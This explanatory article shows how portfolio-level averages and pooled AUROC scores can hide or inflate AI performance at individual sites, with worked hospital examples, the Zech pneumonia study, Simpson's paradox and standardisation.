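# How Average Performance Figures Hide AI Failures at Individual Sites

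## What a portfolio average measures and how it dilutes a failing site

Hospital groups, retail chains and electricity companies often install one artificial intelligence (AI) system at many locations. A hospital group may use the same program in every emergency department to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a retailer may use one model to forecast demand in all its shops. Each location is a site, and the sites together form a portfolio. Managers, vendors and regulators usually judge the system by a portfolio average, a single performance figure for all the sites. This figure is quick to read and statistically steady, but it can stay high while the system fails at particular sites, because successes elsewhere outnumber the failures.

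People who report a portfolio average usually aren't trying to hide anything. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a commercial program that searches chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. An academic health system had run the program in its 17 facilities. The researchers pooled 30,678 scans from two years, compared the program's output with the radiologists' reports, and found that it had flagged 86.8% of the 3,279 scans that showed an embolism. Their main tables split this result by age, sex, race, type of patient and type of clot, but not by facility, so the 86.8% covers all 17 facilities together.

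### The basic measures

In a hypothetical emergency department, 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, so the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) is 10%. If the system flags 85 of those 100, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 85%. If it also flags 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis, staff receive 175 alerts, of which 85 are correct. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 49%.

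At a second hospital, where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same system still catches 85% of true cases and still raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. That makes 17 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the PPV drops to 15%. Staff there answer nearly seven alerts for every case the system catches, compared with about two at the first hospital. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, gives the general rule that predictive values depend on prevalence, so they differ from one group of patients to another.

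Sensitivity and PPV both require a threshold above which the system raises an alert. Many systems first produce a risk score, and two further measures assess the scores themselves. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it using pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. The AUROC is the share of all such pairs in which the patient with the condition has the higher score. If two sepsis patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without sepsis score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The first sepsis patient scores higher than all three of the others and the second scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means perfect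 ranking.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should have it. If 40 do, the model has underestimated the risk by half. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues show with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear to need no advanced surgery.

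### From site results to one figure

For a measure such as sensitivity, the portfolio average is a weighted average of the site results. Write p₁ for the sensitivity at site 1, p₂ for that at site 2, and so on up to the last site, k. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights, which add up to 1. Then

A = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

When an analyst pools all the records, each site's weight is its share of the true cases. If the result at site 1 changes by d and the other sites' results stay the same, the first term becomes w₁(p₁ + d), so the average changes by w₁d. For example, if a clinic contributes 0.2% of the cases and its sensitivity falls from 85% to zero, the portfolio average drops by 0.17 percentage points.

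The weights differ by measure. For PPV, each hospital's weight is its share of the alerts. If the system breaks down at one hospital and raises no alerts there, that hospital has a weight of zero and drops out of the portfolio PPV. The portfolio PPV can even rise if that hospital's alerts used to be less reliable than those at the other hospitals.

Pooling gives a case-weighted average, in which every case counts equally and large sites dominate. In a site-weighted average, every site counts equally. If one large hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases and a sensitivity of 90%, and nine small ones have 20 cases each and a sensitivity of 50%, the case-weighted average is 84% and the site-weighted average is 54%. Both are correct, but the first measures how often the system catches a patient with sepsis, and the second measures how well it does at a typical hospital.

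Medical statisticians draw this distinction for cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) use a fictional trial in which the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does. For a difference in means or proportions, the two averages differ only when the effect varies with cluster size. It can easily do so, since large and small hospitals differ in staffing, experience and the patients they treat. In a more recent consensus document, *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state which weighting they intend. An AI vendor who quotes "average sensitivity" across a hospital group should likewise tell the buyer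 whether patients or hospitals are weighted equally.

Weighting sites equally makes the average less precise. In the example with one large and nine small hospitals, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 1 point for the case-weighted figure and 3.4 points for the site-weighted one, because the nine small hospitals supply little data but carry nine tenths of the weight. Site-weighting also does not expose a single failing site in a large portfolio, since each site still has only a small share of the weight.

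### Fifty hospitals and one collapse

Suppose 50 hospitals each see 40 sepsis cases a year, 2,000 in total. The system catches 34 of the 40 at every hospital, a sensitivity of 85%. The next year is the same except at one hospital, where the system catches only 14 of the 40, perhaps because a software update changed the units of a laboratory test. Sensitivity at that hospital falls to 35%, and 20 more patients with sepsis go without a warning.

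The hospital's weight is 1/50, or 2%. Its result has fallen by 50 points, so the portfolio average falls by 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, from 85% to 84%.

A fall from 85% to 84% might go unnoticed, because the average would vary from year to year as different patients fall ill, even if the system never changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the standard formula for results that are either right or wrong. With n cases and a success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.85 × 0.15/2,000), or 0.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 83.4% to 86.6%, so it includes 84%. Comparing the two years is even less conclusive, because both figures contain chance error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.1 points,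 which is slightly more than the fall.

| | Sepsis cases per year | First year | Second year | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 hospitals | 2,000 | 85% | 84% | −1 point | 1.1 points |
| The failing hospital | 40 | 85% | 35% | −50 points | 9.4 points |

At the failing hospital, the change is more than five times its standard error, so 40 cases are more than enough to establish it. Averaging across all 50 hospitals hides the change, and three hospitals would have to decline as sharply before the portfolio figure fell by clearly more than chance could explain.

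More data would make a change in the average easier to detect but would not show where it occurred. With about 10,000 cases in each year instead of 2,000, a one-point fall would just reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. But the average can fall by one point because one hospital fails badly or because sensitivity slips by one point at all 50, and these situations need entirely different remedies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns more generally that an aggregate in AI evaluation can fail to distinguish between states that matter for its later use. Reporting the worst site's result beside the average would distinguish a failure at one hospital from a small decline at all of them.

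The 0.8-point figure also assumes that the cases are independent. Patients at the same hospital share staff, equipment and record-keeping, so their results tend to be similar. Miller gives a formula that accounts for such groups. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, the formula gave a standard error about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. An analyst who treats the 50 hospitals as a sample from a wider population should expect a larger error for the same reason, which makes a one-point fall even harder to detect.

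The same arithmetic applies to the embolism program. Mansuri and colleagues report a sensitivity of 86.8%, with a 95% interval from 85.6% to 87.9%. If the 17 facilities had contributed equal numbers of embolisms, sensitivity at any one of them could have dropped by 20 points and the overall figure would have stayed within that interval. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened. Sensitivity did vary with the type of clot, from 99.3% for large clots at the main fork of the lung artery to 72.9% for those in its smallest branches, so a facility where more of the clots are small should expect a figure below 86.8%.

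### The case against averages, and for them

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, criticizes aggregate scores more generally. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The example concerns groups of people, but an average across the 50 hospitals hides a failing site in the same way. An aggregate score also depends on the test cases as well as on the system. If the test included only light-skinned faces, accuracy would rise sharply without any improvement in the program. Similarly, a hospital group's average can improve just because the hospitals where the system works well get busier.

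The complaint applies just as strongly to AI systems as they become more general. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) apply it to large language models, which can perform well overall but poorly for rare users, on specialised tasks or in less represented languages.

Neither article proposes abolishing averages, and there are good reasons to keep them. The first is that a portfolio average is more stable than a figure for a single hospital. At a hospital with 40 cases the standard error is 5.6 points, seven times that of the whole portfolio, so a hospital with a true sensitivity of 85% could easily record 80% one year and 90% the next. Fifty such figures would vary widely even if the system worked equally well everywhere, and someone would have to explain low results that were due to chance. Bi and colleagues observe that small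 groups are hard to estimate and easy to "discover" by chance. Burnell and colleagues also warn about cutting data into small pieces, and advise analysts to specify the important breakdowns in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

Averages are also the natural tool for choosing between systems. Suppose one product catches 85% of sepsis cases and a rival 80%, each over 2,000 cases. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and the better product is plain to see. At a single hospital with 40 cases per product it would be 8.5 points, and the comparison would settle nothing. Pooled data did useful work of this kind in the embolism study. The manufacturer had reported a sensitivity of 94.9% when it applied for clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and 3,279 cases were enough to show that the 86.8% in routine use was lower by more than chance would explain.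 (The researchers caution that the patients, and perhaps the software version, were not the same.)

The case-weighted average is the right basis for some decisions about the whole portfolio, such as when a hospital group must buy one system for all its sites or none and wants to catch as many sepsis cases as possible. Kahan and colleagues make the same argument about hospital trials that aim to reduce deaths, because the average over patients measures how switching treatments would affect the population. In the example of the 50 hospitals, the system catches 1,680 of 2,000 cases, or 84%. It may well be the best on the market, in which case the group would be right to keep it. But the group can also switch off or repair the system at a single hospital, and it can't base that decision on the 84% average.

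Dilution affects every average, but portfolio figures can also mislead in other ways. If a forecast is too high at one power plant and too low at another, the errors can cancel, so the total looks accurate even though neither plant has a forecast it can use. A change in the mix of cases can make the average improve while performance gets worse at every site, an instance of Simpson's paradox. And when an analyst computes a measure such as the AUROC over pooled records, many of the pairs it compares match a patient at one hospital with a patient at another. The score then rises if the model merely ranks patients from a hospital where sepsis is common above patients from one where it is rare, which doesn't help a doctor tell apart two patients in the same ward.

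## Why a pooled accuracy score can be higher than the score at any site

Suppose a model's scores depend only on which hospital a patient is in. At hospital A, 50 of 100 patients have sepsis, and everyone gets a risk score of 50%. At hospital B, 10 of 100 patients have it, and everyone gets a score of 10%. Within either hospital, the scores don't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the records are pooled, the AUROC is 0.74.

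The pooled records contain 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. In 4,500 of them, the patient with sepsis is at A and the other patient is at B, and the model ranks all of these correctly. In 500 pairs, the patient with sepsis is at B and the other is at A, and the model ranks all of these incorrectly. In the remaining 3,400 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and have equal scores. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the pooled score is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74.

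### Comparisons within and between sites

The same bookkeeping works for any two sites. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of cases at the two sites, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of non-cases. Write A₁₁ and A₂₂ for the AUROCs at the sites themselves. A₁₂ is the share of correctly ranked pairs when the case comes from site 1 and the non-case from site 2, and A₂₁ is the share when the case comes from site 2 and the non-case from site 1. Then

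pooled AUROC = (n₁m₁A₁₁ + n₂m₂A₂₂ + n₁m₂A₁₂ + n₂m₁A₂₁) / ((n₁ + n₂)(m₁ + m₂))

A portfolio average of sensitivity always lies between the lowest and highest site results. The pooled AUROC is also a weighted average, but its last two terms compare scores across sites, so it can be higher or lower than the AUROC at every site.

With many sites, the between-site terms carry most of the weight in the pooled AUROC. If k sites all have the same number of cases and the same number of non-cases, only 1/k of the case/non-case pairs fall within a site. For 50 such hospitals that is 2%, so 98% of the pairs compare patients at different hospitals.

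### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, demonstrated the problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In total, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on images from other patients at the same hospitals and on the Indiana images.

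The network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images from both hospitals. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers also tried a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule scored 0.861 on the pooled images, higher than the network's score at any of the three sites.

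A gap in prevalence inflates a pooled AUROC whether it comes from real differences between patients or from labelling, and here it came from both. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. In addition, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

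A network must recognise the hospital to exploit the gap, and this turned out to be easy. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the token wasn't essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

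A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker. To test this, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals, then trained a new network on each group.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
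|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled AUROC rose whenever prevalence differed between NIH and Mount Sinai, even when NIH had more of the cases, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai can't be the whole explanation. But scores at Indiana were lower than with balanced training. The size of that decline is uncertain because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

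### What the published counts imply

Zech and colleagues do not divide the 0.931 into within-hospital and between-hospital pairs, but the division can be reconstructed from their other figures. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-cases the system correctly leaves unflagged) imply a prevalence of about 35.8% in the Mount Sinai test images, or roughly 3,003 cases and 5,385 non-cases. At NIH, the prevalence was 1.2%, or about 266 cases and 21,796 non-cases.

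By these counts, about 74% of all pairs consist of a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case (73% at the full dataset's prevalence of 34.2%). Another 18% are entirely from Mount Sinai, 6.5% are entirely from NIH, and fewer than 2% consist of an NIH case and a Mount Sinai non-case. As a check, ranking by hospital alone should score 0.737 plus half of the within-hospital share of 0.247, or 0.860, compared with the published figure of 0.861.

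Within-hospital pairs contribute 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 = 0.194 to the network's pooled score of 0.931. The other 0.737 must come from between-hospital pairs, which make up 75.3% of all pairs, so the network must have ranked about 98% of them correctly. Simply sorting by hospital also ranks about 98% of them correctly. By this reconstruction, the network scored higher than that crude rule (0.931 against 0.861) only because it ranked within-hospital pairs better.

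The same calculation for the networks trained on a single hospital shows what joint training changed.

| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | Pooled AUROC | Between-hospital pairs ranked correctly (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 79% |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 89% |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 98% |
| None (ranking by hospital) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 98% |

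All three networks scored higher on the pooled images than at either hospital. Training on both hospitals' images instead of Mount Sinai's alone raised the pooled AUROC by 0.069, but raised the AUROC at Mount Sinai by only 0.003 and at NIH by 0.016. A manager who saw only the pooled scores would conclude that the extra data had greatly improved pneumonia detection.

The inflated ranking also affects how many alerts staff can expect. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught 95% of cases. At that sensitivity, it cleared 71% of the non-cases in the pooled images, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH. A single threshold for both hospitals could be worse still. If every Mount Sinai image outscored every NIH image, a threshold that caught 95% of the 3,269 cases would flag everyone at Mount Sinai, and all of the 163 or so missed cases would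 be at NIH, where sensitivity would be 39%.

### When pooling lowers the score

Pooling can also make a good model look poor. Suppose that at hospital A, a model scores two cases at 0.3 and 0.4, and two non-cases at 0.1 and 0.2. At hospital B, where a different scanner makes all scores higher, it scores two cases at 0.8 and 0.9, and two non-cases at 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is 1 at each hospital. Pooling the data gives 16 pairs of a case and a non-case. In the four pairs that match a case from A with a non-case from B, the non-case has the higher score, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

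Prevalence is 50% at both hospitals in this example, so differences in scale alone are enough to cause the error. Janes, Longton and Pepe, writing in the *Stata Journal*, use simulated study centres to show that pooling can cause errors in either direction. The pooled curve is too optimistic when the proportion of cases varies across centres, and too pessimistic when only the level of the scores varies. In a real portfolio, both kinds of variation can occur at once and their effects can partly offset each other, so a plausible pooled AUROC is no evidence that either is absent.

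The low figure of 0.75 is still a useful warning if the hospital group plans to use one threshold everywhere. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would flag nobody at A and everybody at B. If each hospital set its own threshold, such as 0.25 at A and 0.75 at B, the model would make no mistakes.

Many pooled figures are harmless. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a model trained on intensive-care records from two Dutch hospitals. Its AUROC, where 100 is perfect, was 70.9 at one hospital, 74.0 at the other and 72.9 on the pooled records, which is close to the average of the two hospitals' scores.

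### Comparing patients at the same site

The remedy is to compare each case only with non-cases from its own site and then average over the sites. Both patients in each pair come from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital gives the model no advantage. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that this within-site figure is the relevant one when a model supports decisions inside a hospital, such as which of its patients to treat.

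The averaging requires a choice of weights. In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, Janes and Pepe propose an adjusted version of the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The adjusted curve is a weighted average of the site curves, or the curve that all sites share if the model separates cases from non-cases equally well at every site. They developed it for any characteristic that might distort a pooled curve, and used it to account for patients' age when evaluating a blood test for prostate cancer. For the jointly trained pneumonia network, the within-site AUROC is 0.77 if each hospital gets equal weight, 0.79 if each within-site pair does, and 0.80 if each case does, all far below 0.931.

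The weights mattered more in van Klaveren and colleagues' example, a model that predicts death after traumatic brain injury. They applied it to 2,081 patients in 35 European centres and measured how well it ranked patients with the c-index, which is similar to the AUROC but accounts for when patients die. The overall c-index was 0.80. Averages of the centres' own figures ranged from 0.75, when all centres counted equally, to 0.84, when the centres with the most precise estimates counted most. When centres were weighted by number of patients, a single centre with 494 patients dominated the average.

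The researchers preferred a method that allows true performance to differ between centres. It gave a mean of 0.77 and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new, comparable centre should fall, of 0.60 to 0.95. A within-site average therefore removes the distortion from between-site pairs, but it can still hide a centre at 0.60, just as a portfolio sensitivity can hide a failing hospital. The figures for individual centres are not safe to take at face value either. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) warn in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* that c-indexes may be too extreme in small centres.

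Prevalence can also differ between groups within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. This difference can raise the AUROC for the whole hospital, just as differences between hospitals raise a pooled AUROC, though the gap in prevalence is much smaller here.

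The pooled figure is the right one when someone has to choose between patients at different sites. A radiologist reading a single queue of X-rays from several hospitals wants to see the most likely pneumonia cases first, and each hospital's prevalence is legitimate information for ranking them. The same holds for a hospital group with one specialist team to send to its sickest patients. Even then, the group should compare the model with a ranking by hospital alone. In the study by Zech and colleagues, such a ranking achieved most of the improvement from 0.5, the score expected by chance, to the model's pooled score of 0.931.

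### Whether current imaging models still recognise the hospital

The networks in the 2018 study are old by the standards of the field. Many developers now build on foundation models, which are large networks trained once on huge collections of images and then reused for many tasks. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier learns to make the diagnosis from them.

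The features still identify the hospital. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models for microscope images of tissue, using 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. For nine of the ten models, the 50 images with features most similar to a patch's shared its medical centre more often than its cancer type. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which compares 20 models, also describes centre differences that persist in current systems.

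Training a model on more varied data won't necessarily remove the signal that identifies a site, because that signal is already in the images. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, measured how well simple classifiers could identify the site of a brain scan, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored about 0.9 with features from pretrained models, and did just as well with features from an untrained network. They scored 0.95 using the scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, without any network. The same shrunken scan gave only 0.33 for the patient's sex. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis made little difference, which points to the equipment and scan settings, though Rahbar notes that unrecorded factors such as head movement could contribute.

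The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that being able to recognise the hospital does not by itself show that a model relies on it. De Jong and colleagues have more direct evidence. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the one in five expected if the centre had no influence.

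But a model may fail at a new site for other reasons. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, trained classifiers to recognise the type of MRI scan from features of brain scans in 16 public datasets, then tested them on a seventeenth. The task was easy within every dataset, but most of the eight sets of features did poorly on the unseen one. The features that separated one scan type from another differed between datasets, and four methods of removing the dataset signal did not help. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers trained models on images from which they had removed the clinically relevant region. These models had AUROCs close to 0.5 on outside datasets, as expected if they depended on local clues, but models given only the relevant region often did no better.

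Attempts to remove information about the hospital from a model's features have had mixed results. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) penalised a chest X-ray model during training whenever its features revealed which of two collections an image came from. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two collections apart fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. On a third collection, the AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.780 to 0.724 and varied much more between training runs, so the penalty brought no reliable benefit.

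Results in pathology are more encouraging. In an experiment by Zhang on the foundation model UNI, described in the 2026 review, a similar method cut the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Other researchers measure progress with PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its robustness index runs from 0 to 1 and is high when similarity between features reflects biology rather than the medical centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training raised the index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, with comparatively small changes in how well the features separated the biological classes.

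Hiding the hospital's identity can also discard useful information. The review notes that scanner, hospital and protocol may correlate with disease severity or how doctors refer patients. At Mount Sinai, a portable X-ray often meant the patient was too unstable to be moved, which a doctor would want to consider.

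## When every site gets worse and the average improves

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. Pooled accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest site results, but a pooled AUROC can lie outside that range because it also compares patients at different hospitals. Pooled accuracy can still rise from one year to the next while accuracy falls at every site, because each site's share of the cases can change.

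Suppose a hospital group's AI system handles 10,000 cases a year. In the first year, 80% of the cases come from large hospitals, where the system is 90% accurate, and 20% come from small hospitals, where it is 70% accurate. In the second year, accuracy drops by two percentage points at both kinds of hospital, but 95% of the cases now come from the large ones.

| | Cases, year one | Correct | Accuracy | Cases, year two | Correct | Accuracy |
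|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospitals | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% | 9,500 | 8,360 | 88% |
| Small hospitals | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 500 | 340 | 68% |
| All hospitals | 10,000 | 8,600 | 86% | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row would report that the system had improved by a point.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who analysed it in 1951. It occurs when an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in each of the groups that make it up. The best-known real example compares two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a keyhole procedure. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the counts of successful treatments.

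| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large or multiple stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better than the keyhole procedure for small stones and for large ones, yet worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and doctors chose open surgery for 77% of patients with large stones and the keyhole procedure for 76% of patients with small ones. The overall figures therefore compare open surgery on mostly hard cases with the keyhole procedure on mostly easy ones.

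According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a reversal requires the grouping variable to be associated with both the outcome and whatever the analyst is comparing. In the hospital example, hospital size is associated with accuracy (90% against 70%) and with the year (large hospitals have 80% of cases in one year and 95% in the other). Without the association with the year, both averages would use the same weights, so lower accuracy at every site would produce a lower average.

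The site figures also limit how much a change in the mix of cases can raise the average. If the best result in year two were below the worst result in year one, the average would fall however the cases moved. Here the large hospitals' 88% in year two is far above the small hospitals' 70% in year one, so a large enough shift of cases to the large hospitals can raise the average even though both groups got worse.

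The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That figure is only a rough guide to real portfolios, where the mix can change for reasons related to performance. For instance, if staff at the small hospitals lose trust in the system and stop using it, its weakest results drop out of the average.

Some researchers use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) looked for side effects of training language models to reduce one kind of bias. The combined results showed no harm to other groups, but in ambiguous contexts the models got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but since only some contexts got worse, it is closer to an average of fifty hospitals hiding one that is failing.

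### Separating the mix from the performance

An analyst can split the change in a portfolio average into two parts:

change in average = sum of (new weight − old weight) × old accuracy + sum of new weight × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

Both sums run over all the sites. The first is the mix part, the change that would have occurred if accuracy had stayed the same everywhere. For the hospital group it is 0.15 × 90 − 0.15 × 70 = +3 points. The second is the performance part, 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−2) = −2 points. Together they give the observed rise of one point. Because the mix part is +3 points, accuracy could have dropped by almost three points at every hospital and the portfolio figure would still have risen.

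When sites change by different amounts, the split between performance and mix depends on which year's weights the analyst uses. If the small hospitals had dropped to 60% instead of 68%, the average would still have risen, to 86.6%. The new weights would give a performance part of −2.4 points and a mix part of +3.0, while the old weights would give −3.6 and +4.2. Both are valid, but a group that switches between them from year to year can't compare its own reports.

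The usual fix is standardisation, which means computing every year's average with the same weights. With the first year's weights of 80% and 20%, the group's accuracy falls from 86% to 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 68 = 84%. The method also works for the kidney stones. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, and applying those weights to both treatments gives success rates of 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the keyhole procedure. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same reweighting and also ranks open surgery first.

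Standardisation can also make comparisons between sites fairer. *Standardization or Standardizing*, a teaching resource, describes a city hospital where 5.5% of patients die and a rural one where 3.0% do. Comparing these raw rates is unfair to the city hospital because 90% of its patients arrive in poor condition.

Fixed weights have drawbacks. A hospital that closes has no second-year result to put into the formula, and weights from several years ago may no longer resemble the current portfolio. The group in the example should report both figures, since 87% is the share of this year's patients for whom the system was right and 84% is better for tracking the system itself. Standardisation also does not prevent dilution, because a single failing hospital still has only a small weight.

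### The ecological fallacy

Simpson's paradox is easily confused with the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson compared American states using the 1930 census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later corrected to −0.46). But among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate. They tended to settle in states where native-born people were more literate.

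A hospital group could make the same mistake with one accuracy figure per site. Hospitals with more elderly patients may have higher accuracy because they have newer scanners, even if the system does worse on elderly patients than on younger ones in each of them. A manager who sees only the site figures may wrongly conclude that the system works well for the elderly.

The two problems need different remedies. In Simpson's paradox, the analyst has results for each group, but combining them reverses the conclusion, so the analyst has to decide which comparison is right. In the ecological fallacy, the analyst has only site totals, and reweighting them cannot show what happened to different groups of patients within a site, so the manager would need accuracy by age at each hospital.

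### When the combined figure is the right one

The hospital group's table also fits an explanation in which nothing went wrong, so the site figures are not always the ones to trust.

Suppose the AI system didn't change in year two, but the group began transferring 1,500 patients a year from small hospitals to large ones, which have better scanners. The system would have been right about 1,060 of these patients (71%) at the small hospitals, and it is right about 1,160 (77%) at the large ones. Results for everyone else stay the same, at 7,200 correct out of 8,000 at the large hospitals and 340 out of 500 at the small ones. These numbers reproduce the whole table.

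Accuracy fell at both kinds of hospital only because the transferred patients were harder cases than the large hospitals' usual patients and slightly easier than the patients who stayed behind. The transfers produced 100 more correct results and did not make the system less accurate for anyone else. The plain average of 87% therefore measures the policy's benefit correctly, and judging the policy by the standardised figure of 84% would make a success look like a failure.

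No statistical test on the figures in the table can distinguish these stories. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) argues that the choice between overall and site figures depends on what caused what. Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem holds that an action which makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the groups. A software update doesn't move patients between hospitals, so if it lowers accuracy at every site, it must lower accuracy overall. Any rise in the average then has another cause, and the site figures are the ones to use. A transfer policy does move patients, so the theorem does not apply, and splitting the results by site removes the effect that the hospital group wants to measure.

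Pearl gives a more general rule, the back-door criterion, for deciding whether to split by a variable. The variable must not be an effect of the action, and splitting by it must block every route that connects the action to the outcome through the action's causes. Stone size meets both conditions if every such route runs through it. It influenced the doctors' choice of treatment and the chance of success, but the treatment did not influence it. In other cases neither table is correct, because the analyst also needs a variable that nobody recorded.

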